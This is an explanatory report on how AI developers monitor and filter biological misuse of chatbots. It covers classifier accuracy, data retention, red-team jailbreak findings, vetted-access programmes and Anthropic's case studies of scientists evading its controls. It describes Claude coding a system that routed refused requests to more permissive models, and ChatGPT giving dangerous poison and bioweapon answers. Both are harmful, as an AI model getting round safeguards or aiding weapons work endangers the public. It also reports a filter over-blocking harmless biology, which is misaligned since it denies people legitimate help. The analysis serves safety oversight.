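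Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, developed with more than 100 customers. Its monitors examine a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. The flags go to the customer, whose own staff interpret them, and no Anthropic employee has to look.

These systems should be much better than checking each message alone, but they remove the developer's human reviewer, and OpenAI had justified human review on the grounds that automated systems miss intent. A bank's security team can probably handle the alerts well, because it knows its employees and wants to catch anyone misusing the bank's account. But a company set up to hide a weapons programme would receive the alerts about itself. Much therefore depends on how carefully developers check customers before granting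 these terms.

OpenAI can end zero retention for a particular customer on particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It can then store the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. It must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a customer who is misusing the models time to stop or leave.

### Who reads the chats, and how long does the company keep them?

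The privacy objection is that developers scan everyone's conversations to find a very small number of dangerous users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished research, and a mistaken flag may let a stranger read what they wrote. The businesses that negotiated with Anthropic had more specific objections, since many of them must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety, and those rules don't allow Anthropic's reviewers to see it.

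Developers reply that they cannot find patterns without records, and that very few people see the records. Anthropic promises that, by default, no employee can read the stored conversations of the business customers who lost zero retention. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. OpenAI writes that its reviewers use secure systems, have limited access to user information, and have a duty of confidentiality.

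The companies' retention rules differ considerably between services:

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Deleted within 30 days of the user deleting them | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Fable and Mythos models for businesses that previously had zero retention | 30 days by default | Possibly longer |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
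| OpenAI API, zero retention | No monitoring logs of content | Same, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material or under the special terms for severe risks |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the long retention periods for Claude's consumer plans, and Anthropic has the same rule for flagged chats in its work plans. Keeping scores for seven years could help investigators recognise someone who returns long after a ban. But the two-year period applies once an automated system flags a chat as a violation, even if no person has confirmed it. If the system wrongly flags the student's vaccine question, Anthropic may keep the conversation for two years. The policy includes no promise to delete it sooner if a reviewer finds nothing wrong.

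Another complaint is that a company may also use flagged chats for training. Anthropic lets consumers opt out of having their conversations used to train its models. But according to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety Review Override*, an outside reading of the company's privacy policy, Anthropic may still train on conversations it flags for safety review. Such examples would help improve a classifier, but a user who opted out might reasonably have expected none of their conversations to be used for training.

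The developers' reply is fairly convincing on who can read the conversations but weaker on how long they are kept. The developers also favour customers with bargaining power. Large businesses objected to 30 days of storage and got a new system. Eligible organisations can hold their own encryption keys and get records of who has accessed their data. Anthropic's June rule left consumer plans unchanged because the company was already storing those conversations.

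## How accurate are the filters, and what do their mistakes cost?

A filter can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. The rest are false positives, so when precision is low, most of the people a filter stops have done nothing wrong. Developers can usually raise recall by setting a filter to flag more items, but precision then tends to fall. For example, a filter that blocked every message would have perfect recall but make the product unusable.

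The two kinds of error harm different people. If a filter misses a dangerous request, the answer might help someone build a weapon. A false positive denies a student or a virologist an answer, and may also send their conversation to a reviewer.

### OpenAI's figures from July 2025

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it published test results for both of the automated checks around the model. The results are old, but they are a useful baseline because OpenAI also explained how it built each test.

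| Check | What it has to tell apart | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | Samples resembling ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology | Deliberately hard examples | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The topic classifier missed 4% of the biology content, and about a quarter of what it flagged wasn't biology. These false positives mostly waste computing power and matter little to users, because the classifier only selects what the monitor checks next. The labels in this test were synthetic, which presumably means that software rather than people assigned them. If so, the score partly measures how closely the classifier matches another automated system.

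The monitor's errors are more serious. It missed about 16 of every 100 harmful examples, and about 35 of every 100 flags were wrong. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose, filling it with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and with cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each example by hand. The monitor probably does better on everyday traffic, but someone seriously seeking a weapon would also send disguised and borderline requests, so the hard test may be more realistic for that person.

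OpenAI also measured how often the model gave a safe response without the filters. It did so on 87.9% of prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and on 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. An earlier model, o4-mini, scored 77.9% and 90.5%. The 97.3% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra isn't comparable with these figures because it was measured on a different set of attacks, written to defeat older models.

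### Why most alarms are false

Even with a very good filter, most of the people flagged will be innocent if almost everyone screened is innocent. A worked example shows how strong this effect is. The two recall figures in it are OpenAI's, and the other inputs are assumptions.

Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about biology are harmful. Suppose also that the two checks make their mistakes independently and together wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

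1. The topic classifier passes on 96 of the 100 harmful conversations.
2. The monitor catches 83.8% of those 96, which is about 80. The other 20 of the original 100 get past the filters.
3. The checks also flag 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which is about 1,000.
4. Of roughly 1,080 flags, 80 are right, or about 7%.

A reviewer working through these flags would open twelve or thirteen harmless conversations for every harmful one. The filter handles 99.9% of harmless conversations correctly, but there are about 10,000 times as many of them as harmful ones, so the few mistakes swamp the real finds. The result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate:

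| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 44% |

Assuming that the two checks miss conversations independently makes little difference here. The system blocks a conversation only if both checks flag it. It would catch about 80 of the 100 if the two never missed the same conversation, and about 84 if the monitor missed everything the classifier missed.

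Independence between the filters and the model's own training matters much more, because a harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail. Given 100 prompts as hard as the ones the red teamers wrote, the model would answer about 12 unsafely. If the filters caught 80% of those answers, two or three would get through. If whatever fooled the model also fooled the filters, all 12 could. That risk is a good reason for OpenAI's later decision to train Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers.

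Readers can't work out the real false-alarm rate from the published precision of 0.647, because precision depends on how many harmless examples the testers included. For every 100 harmful examples in the test, the monitor caught about 84, and a precision of 0.647 means that it also wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones. That is about 46% of the harmless examples if the test had equal numbers of each kind, but under 5% if it had ten harmless examples for every harmful one. OpenAI doesn't give the ratio. It also picked unusually difficult examples, so even the test's own false-alarm rate would be a poor guide to how often the monitor wrongly flags ordinary questions, such as one about a flu jab.

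An outsider cannot judge the burden on ordinary users without knowing what share of real conversations the system flags and what share of those flags reviewers uphold.

### Newer figures from live traffic

Anthropic's researchers have published the first of those two numbers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues ran their filter on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service. The filter raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations out of the 5,000. At the same rate, a million conversations would produce 3,800 extra refusals. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues considered this rate high enough to limit the system's use in practice.

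*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that its newer filter design flags 0.05% of traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. This figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter runs on real traffic and records what it would have flagged.

The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false-alarm rate across all conversations can't be much higher than that. Among biology conversations it could be far higher, because most conversations are about other things. If biology conversations made up 5% of the traffic and received all the flags, the filter would flag 1% of them. By the table above, nearly all of those flags would be wrong if harmful requests were as rare as in the example.

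These results also depend on what the filter is meant to block. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs against requests for help with CBRN weapons. Five months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked requests about nearly all of biology. A design that rarely blocks legitimate users when it targets weapons questions can block many of them when the developer extends it to dual-use research, even if it classifies every request correctly.

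Neither flag rate measures recall, the share of harmful conversations that the filters catch. Developers can count the conversations their filters flag, but they need another way to find the harmful ones the filters miss, so they hire people to attack the system.

### What the attackers found

Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked 16 experienced red teamers to get dangerous biological content out of it. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look. Of these 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that it either fixed the problem behind each one or decided on closer review that its rules allowed the content. It does not say how many fell into each group, so up to 16 may have been real failures.

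Sixteen out of 179 is not a failure rate, because the testers submitted only what seemed worth reporting and OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind those submissions. In 25 of the 69 additional submissions, the testers reported that the model had been too cautious about safe biology, even though their job was to make the system fail by being too permissive.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing and patching. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. OpenAI had let the institute read the monitors' reasoning and the policy they enforced, an advantage that an ordinary attacker would lack. FAR.AI tested the system for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attack past some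 of the layers but not all. It judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

The seven patches show that OpenAI could fix the attacks the institute found, but they are much weaker evidence that no others remain, particularly as the attacks turned up over several rounds. OpenAI accepts that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It set up a team to fix such problems quickly. It also set up a bug bounty, in which selected researchers try to use a single jailbreak to get answers to a series of biology questions.

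The result from January 2026 looks better. None of the red teamers who attacked the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* found a universal jailbreak that could consistently extract highly detailed answers to every target question about CBRN weapons. But an attack that worked on half the questions wouldn't count as universal, even though a single answer might be all an expert needs.

Later announcements are not always comparable. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described outside attempts to break the new model's cybersecurity safeguards and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For chemistry and biology, it summarised tests of how much the model could help a weapons project, which do not show whether the filters would block that help.

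### Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

Anthropic accepted a very large number of false positives with Fable 5. It promoted the model in June 2026 partly on its ability to help with drug discovery, but sent almost every biology question to an older model. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet. By August, it was Opus 5.

People noticed the rerouting at once, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers. The rerouting also affected chemistry and cybersecurity. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the over-blocking as a running joke and quoted one observer's complaint that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. The published complaints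 come from AI researchers and unnamed users, so they are better evidence of general annoyance than of lost laboratory work.

The August revision brought a large improvement for the general public. Anthropic first said that it cut all biology-related fallbacks across its products by 85%. In September, it described the same change as an 85% drop in how often the filter fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure includes fallbacks Anthropic wanted, while the second covers only mistakes on simple questions. Both could be true if nearly all the original fallbacks came from simple questions, which is quite plausible for a product that the public uses. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying counts, so nobody outside the company can check.

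The more important gap is that Anthropic gave no figure for recall on harmful requests, for either the old filter or the new one. It said it had verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. A company could cut fallbacks by 85% just by making its filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says it instead taught the classifier finer distinctions and gave up part of a wide safety margin in which nearly everything was harmless. If so, the change may have reduced safety very little. Recall figures for both filters on the same set of harmful requests would have shown how much, without helping attackers much.

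The revision did little to help professionals. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered discounted plans to academic laboratories and credits of up to $50,000 per project, but biologists and chemists could spend the credits only on Opus-class models. Fable 5.1 kept this restriction in September.

Anthropic's results give some idea of what those researchers were missing. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic had it design proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and outside laboratories tested the designs. Anthropic reports that nearly 50% worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Molecular design is one of the subjects that Fable hands to a weaker model.

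Anthropic went further than rerouting questions in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the announcement on 30 November, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2.

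The pause makes everyone wait, which reverses the choice Anthropic made in June, when it released a strong model with a crude filter. Amodei's stated reason covers safety and security in general, so the pause doesn't prove that the biology filter had failed. But it may mean that Anthropic no longer thinks a broad block and a weaker fallback model are enough for future models.

### Letting vetted scientists through

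No classifier can tell a vaccine developer from an attacker who types the same words, so AI developers have turned to trusted access, in which they loosen safeguards for users whose identity, institution and purpose they have checked. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

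OpenAI offers two levels of access. An organisation that wants the ordinary models with fewer restrictions fills in the *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. The applicant must prove who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they have authority to apply on its behalf. The research has to fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, and OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. Once the organisation is approved, the monitor allows more dual-use help but still blocks the most dangerous categories.

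The higher level is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models that OpenAI built for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained its general model, GPT-5.5, further on biology and taught it not to refuse sophisticated questions in the field. On a test of predicting how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the outcome, Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. OpenAI rates Rosalind High for biology and chemistry but below Critical.

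Before granting access to Rosalind, OpenAI reviews the applicant's mission, intended use, oversight of research and ability to control who uses the model. It also runs business verification and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Selected government bodies can get access through a separate route for purposes such as biodefence and public-health planning. Approved customers must limit access to staff who need it and remove it when they no longer do.

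OpenAI does not use automated monitors to block Rosalind's answers in real time, as it does for its widely available flagship models. Rosalind does refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help with a biological weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting, and looks for misuse afterwards using classifiers, signals from the account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It can then demand explanations, or restrict or end the customer's access.

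Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Members get versions of Claude that allow professional research and development but keep all other safeguards. In June, only selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme, could use Mythos 5. By September the company had enrolled the programme's first members and planned to open it to more scientists. The newest model on offer is Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. The software directory TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as Fable 5.2 without the cyber and biology safeguards. This probably overstates the difference, because Anthropic described the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 as more permissive rather than absent.

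Anthropic's September announcement mentions "vetted individuals and organizations" but doesn't list what the company checks. OpenAI has been more forthcoming on this point.

The case for trusted access is strong, partly because of how many false alarms filters would raise among approved scientists. Suppose that, after vetting, only one in a million of these scientists' conversations is harmful. In a million conversations, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones and catch at most one harmful one. The actual false-alarm rate would probably be much higher, because these scientists' work involves the borderline questions that are hardest to classify. Trusted access also lets a developer keep strict limits on the public model without holding up professionals' research.

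### Who gets left out, and who gets in

OpenAI's conditions suit a university or a drug company. On the application form, the organisation must attest that it has misconduct policies, channels for reporting wrongdoing, controls against insider threats, and a named person responsible for managing those threats and overseeing access. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities if others bring claims over use that breaks the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from doing so.

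A large institution already has staff to handle matters such as insider threats, but a two-person company with a good idea may not. A researcher between jobs can't show that a project fits an institution's mission. OpenAI's requirements don't mention size, and a small firm may well be approved, but the paperwork is a greater burden for it. Anthropic's reference to individuals suggests that its programme might suit these applicants better, depending on how it vets them.

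Access can also depend on nationality. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. A vaccine laboratory in Kenya or France would have had to use an Opus model, however careful its staff were. A US company has reasons to start with US institutions, since it can check them more easily and the government can help. But infectious disease research is international, and some of the people who most need help with an outbreak will be working where it occurs, which may be outside the US.

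Vetting can also let in the wrong person. A dishonest employee at an approved institute could pass because their identity and affiliation are real and their project fits the institute's mission. They may also have a laboratory and the training to use what the model gives them. OpenAI's specialists saw the largest gains from ChatGPT agent among people with some laboratory training, and most users these programmes approve have such training. Someone could also steal an approved user's login.

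OpenAI listed trusted access among the remaining risks of ChatGPT agent but called the risk minimal because access is subject to strict conditions and vetting. However, vetting an institution gives only limited assurance about each person in it. The terms leave much of the vetting of individuals to the customer, and applicants attest to their insider controls by ticking boxes on a form. The 24-hour rule helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

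Rosalind's design makes this more concerning. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI insisted that it did not rely on the model's training alone, and that training failed on about 12% of the hardest prompts. With Rosalind, an insider who gets past the model's refusals will see the answer, and OpenAI may find out later. The danger is lower because OpenAI did not train Rosalind specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, and Rosalind did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of virology troubleshooting.

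Even so, a real-time filter that blocks only requests for help with weaponization seems worth keeping. Legitimate scientists have almost no reason to ask for this help, so the filter should rarely block their work. OpenAI already runs one for the trusted customers who use its ordinary models.

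## What misuse have developers found on their own services?

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives the most detailed public account of what this monitoring has found. One section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, or tried to, for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company in any industry had published such evidence before.

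None of the five users said they wanted a weapon. They were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk.

Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable and novel, so they can't show how common such use is. All five cases took place on its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos. The report has no section on chemical weapons, although two of the biological cases involve toxins.

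### Two projects that the classifier restricted

The first investigation began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger biological property. In this case, it could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus.

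The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. This led Anthropic to investigate further, and it found the covert platform described earlier. Many of the platform's users were virologists, and they had links to both civilian and military institutions.

Anthropic doesn't name the model that received the request. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform, but the operator was back within days.

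The chikungunya research evidently continued too, despite the refusal. Claude later helped edit documents that came out of it, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the editing helped. NBC News, as quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic had blocked all the researchers' attempts. This was true of the grant application but not of the later editing.

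After the bans, the platform's developer also extended its system for passing on refused requests. The system had sent them to one other company's model, and the later version sent them to more permissive models generally. Claude wrote much of the code for that version, so Anthropic's safeguards missed work that helped people get round them. The physician and journalist Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic did not name the other company's model or say whether it had answered. If that model did answer, the block mainly moved the request to a company less likely to notice it.

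The second case, also from May 2026, involved a researcher outside the US who was planning to study how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. This knowledge could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone create one. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, though they don't yet spread efficiently between humans.

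Anthropic was suspicious of both the subject and the researcher's behaviour. The researcher worked in a credible institutional setting but had hidden their identity and location to use Claude from an unsupported region. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models kept the work to these two.

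Claude helped the researcher use the scientific literature, design the study, analyse data and prioritise experiments. Anthropic judged this help to be limited, "primarily clerical" and much less than a more capable model would have given. The comparison with stronger models is plausible, but "clerical" is a poor description of helping to design a study and choose its experiments.

Although Anthropic calls the project a research plan in its very early phases, it also presents the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. It thinks the group probably had samples of the virus. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a plan and some samples don't show that anyone has made a more dangerous virus. Anthropic banned the researcher's account.

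### Three projects that went largely unblocked

Claude gave more substantial help in the third case. A user had Opus 5 draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The application came from a state-associated laboratory and described access to high-containment facilities. It proposed to study how these viruses disable immune defences. Opus 5 wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans.

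The account had attracted suspicion because its owner had hidden where it came from and because it shared infrastructure with accounts Anthropic had already banned. It turned out to be the reseller account mentioned earlier. The classifier didn't block the grant application, because the research was dual-use and explicitly focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic banned the account.

Anthropic doesn't quantify the uplift in this case. Scientists often spend weeks on a grant application, so the customer probably saved a lot of time. The hypothesis and experimental design are also scientific contributions, but Anthropic doesn't report how good they were, and much work remains between a well-written application and a successful experiment.

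The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. In one, a researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venom toxins and build software for designing improved versions. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Anthropic had several reasons for concern:

- The atlas covered molecules that cause paralysis as well as ones that relieve pain.
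- Some came from toxins under export controls agreed by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that tries to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons.
- The work was part of a state-supported programme, in a place where international assessments had already raised concerns about this class of toxins.

Anthropic adds that the researchers knew about the risk, because they cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design. The citations are weak evidence of bad intent, since a conscientious scientist would cite the same articles.

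In the fifth case, a researcher used Claude to redesign a range of toxins for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims, and to work on a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher also used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports, and told it to be vague about which toxin and viral protein were involved. This is probably the most suspicious detail in the two toxin cases, because scientists normally tell their funders what they are working on. But the researcher may have had an ordinary reason, such as protecting unpublished results.

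Anthropic doesn't say which models the two toxin researchers used or how much the models helped them. It says their work went largely unimpeded "by design". The classifier was meant to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these users were trained researchers designing new molecules. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases in May 2026 for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have been able to continue.

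The broader filter on Fable 5 would probably have flagged all three projects. But it would then have passed them to Opus 5, the model that wrote the orthopoxvirus application. Opus 5 may be less capable in biology than Fable 5, but the application suggests that Opus 5 is already useful to a professional.

All five users also had more training than the novices these safeguards were mainly built to stop. Their cases show that a filter can work as intended and still miss the projects that most worry Anthropic's investigators. Anthropic left typical misuse out of its report, so the absence of novices from these cases doesn't mean they aren't trying.

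### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder noted that Anthropic did not identify these projects or state how many had that potential. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, blurred the distinction by referring to about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity".

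The sweep had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the institutions in it do an unusual amount of risky work. A similar search of accounts at large American or European universities would almost certainly find dual-use projects too, because much vaccine and drug research is dual-use. The sweep also counted only activity that Anthropic could link to an institution, so it would have missed anyone who hid that link well.

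Anthropic found 35 research efforts in a single month. This is better evidence about access to its services, because it shows that the company's regional blocks are not keeping these institutions out.

### Can a developer tell what the research is for?

In an interview reported by Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. He found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research at all.

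Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks this proves much less than it seems to. He told Gounder that studying the pathogens in the report isn't suspicious in itself, because they circulate naturally and threaten public health. A military connection isn't suspicious in itself either, since the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. In his view, it isn't possible to determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme.

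Koblentz would want to know what the researcher had published, how the institution was funded, which organisations it was linked to, and whether other evidence suggested that the country had an active weapons programme. Anthropic may know some of this about the users it identified, but outside experts can't look up the rest because Anthropic withheld the users' names and countries.

The efforts to hide are also ambiguous. Koblentz said that the users might have wanted to keep their work secret, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or might just have wanted to use the best tools, as scientists ordinarily do. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks to obtain the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

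That explanation fits most of the evidence at least as well as the alarming one. A researcher in a blocked country has to get round Anthropic's controls to use Claude even for a harmless project, so evading them is poor evidence of a weapons programme. Sending refused requests to another model could also be innocent. Anthropic's filters have blocked large amounts of legitimate biology, and people running a platform for honest virologists would want a way round them.

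Anthropic argues that the scientists could be sincere and still be contributing to a weapons programme. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that ran a secret biological weapons programme and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist who honestly tells Claude that a project is for a vaccine may not know what the project's sponsors want.

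The historical point is sound, but if a sincere medical purpose is compatible with a weapons programme, nothing a researcher types can clear them of suspicion. Settling the question requires evidence about the institution, which intelligence agencies are more likely to have than an AI company.

Some people claimed much more than Anthropic had. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also treated weapons development as established fact. Gounder's article is careful about intent, but its subtitle says Anthropic blocked "five concerning chats", when three of the five projects had gone largely unblocked.

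Outsiders cannot check the cases themselves. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed the report in advance. She considered it real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. But reviewing a report is different from examining the conversations behind it. The authorities that received Anthropic's findings are better able to test them.

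Anthropic also had interests of its own. It was planning to list its shares on the stock market that autumn (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The cases support its arguments for keeping customers' data and limiting access to advanced biology, both of which had annoyed customers. But a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have revealed that its model drafted a poxvirus grant application for a covert customer. The report seems to be better evidence of what Anthropic's investigators saw than of what the scientists wanted.

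### Why Anthropic treats the cases as warnings

Anthropic concludes that researchers linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use work and routinely get around its controls to use Claude for it. It does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack close.

Anthropic is worried about this now mainly because the models keep improving. The bird flu researcher could use only two weak models and, by Anthropic's estimate, gained little. Opus 5 could draft a whole research proposal. If the same people keep finding ways to get access, each new model will help them more. This argument is persuasive, and it holds even if no one in the five cases had bad intentions.

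Anthropic also thinks that missing malicious activity is a much worse mistake than banning a legitimate user. Volz reported that it erred on the side of caution because a miss could have severe consequences. That is reasonable for research on a virus that could cause a pandemic, but less obviously right for a venom project that may produce a painkiller, since toxins don't spread and a mistaken ban could set back useful medical research.

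Another reason is that developers may see things that governments don't. Researchers sometimes reveal confidential details when they ask for help. In the fifth case, the user had to discuss material that the official progress reports would leave vague. Anthropic hopes that learning about such work early will give governments time to respond through policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Records of these conversations could be valuable to an intelligence agency even if the developer can't interpret them.

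Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, and that developers also need trusted access and enough stored data to spot misuse. Weber agrees about trusted access. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and that their researchers should therefore not have these models. This argument is stronger than calling the five users weapons developers, because it rests on what the states are doing rather than on individual scientists' motives.

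Trusted access would not have dealt with every case. The bird flu researcher was willing to spend weeks working with Anthropic's weakest models, which would stay available under a scheme that restricted only the strongest ones. The reseller account shows that people can also share access once someone has obtained it, so identity checks would need to cover shared access to be very effective.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them. In remarks quoted by Gounder, he added that the bad news was that these efforts were voluntary.

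### What other developers have disclosed

If Anthropic is right that its disclosure was the first, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had published nothing comparable by September 2026. The topics of their regular threat reports are consistent with that.

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists the abuses as authoritarian control of populations, coercion of other states, scams, hacking and covert influence. The list doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. The February 2026 edition highlighted a Chinese influence operator that used more than one AI model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation, whose accounts used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas.

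Google's equivalent, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), concentrates on how attackers use AI to exploit software flaws and break into systems. Microsoft's threat intelligence team also reports on hacking. In July 2026 it described a technique, which Anthropic had also encountered, for stealing data and delivering malicious software.

Other companies may have found biological misuse without publishing similar case studies. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal revealed that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked about poisons and biological weapons the previous summer (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). At least one other developer probably knows about the chikungunya platform, because Anthropic shared its findings with the companies affected.

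Developers have good reasons to keep such findings private. Publishing a case can alert the people involved, and it may damage the reputation of an innocent scientist whose colleagues recognise the project. A developer could also give its evidence to the authorities without telling the public. But Anthropic described its five cases without naming anyone, and other developers could do the same. Until they do, nobody outside these companies can judge whether Anthropic's cases are unusual.

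## When has harmful content got through, and how serious was it?

The Wall Street Journal made public the best-known case of dangerous answers reaching ordinary users. It reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that the chatbot had given some of them detailed answers. Pearl lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons.

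Much of the coverage that followed did not distinguish between whether the model answered, whether the answer was correct, and whether it would have helped someone act. A chatbot can answer a question it should have refused and still give a would-be poisoner nothing useful, because the instructions may be wrong or may depend on a skill that takes years to learn.

### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

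The questions followed an upgrade to ChatGPT in summer 2025. Pearl dates them to that summer, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onwards. OpenAI told the Journal that most concerned poisons, although biological weapons got more attention.

The Decoder reports that some users received step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, even high school biology students could follow. Experts on biology and terrorism who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter whom the Journal did not name. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that the reviewers thought some answers could be useful in a mass-casualty attack.

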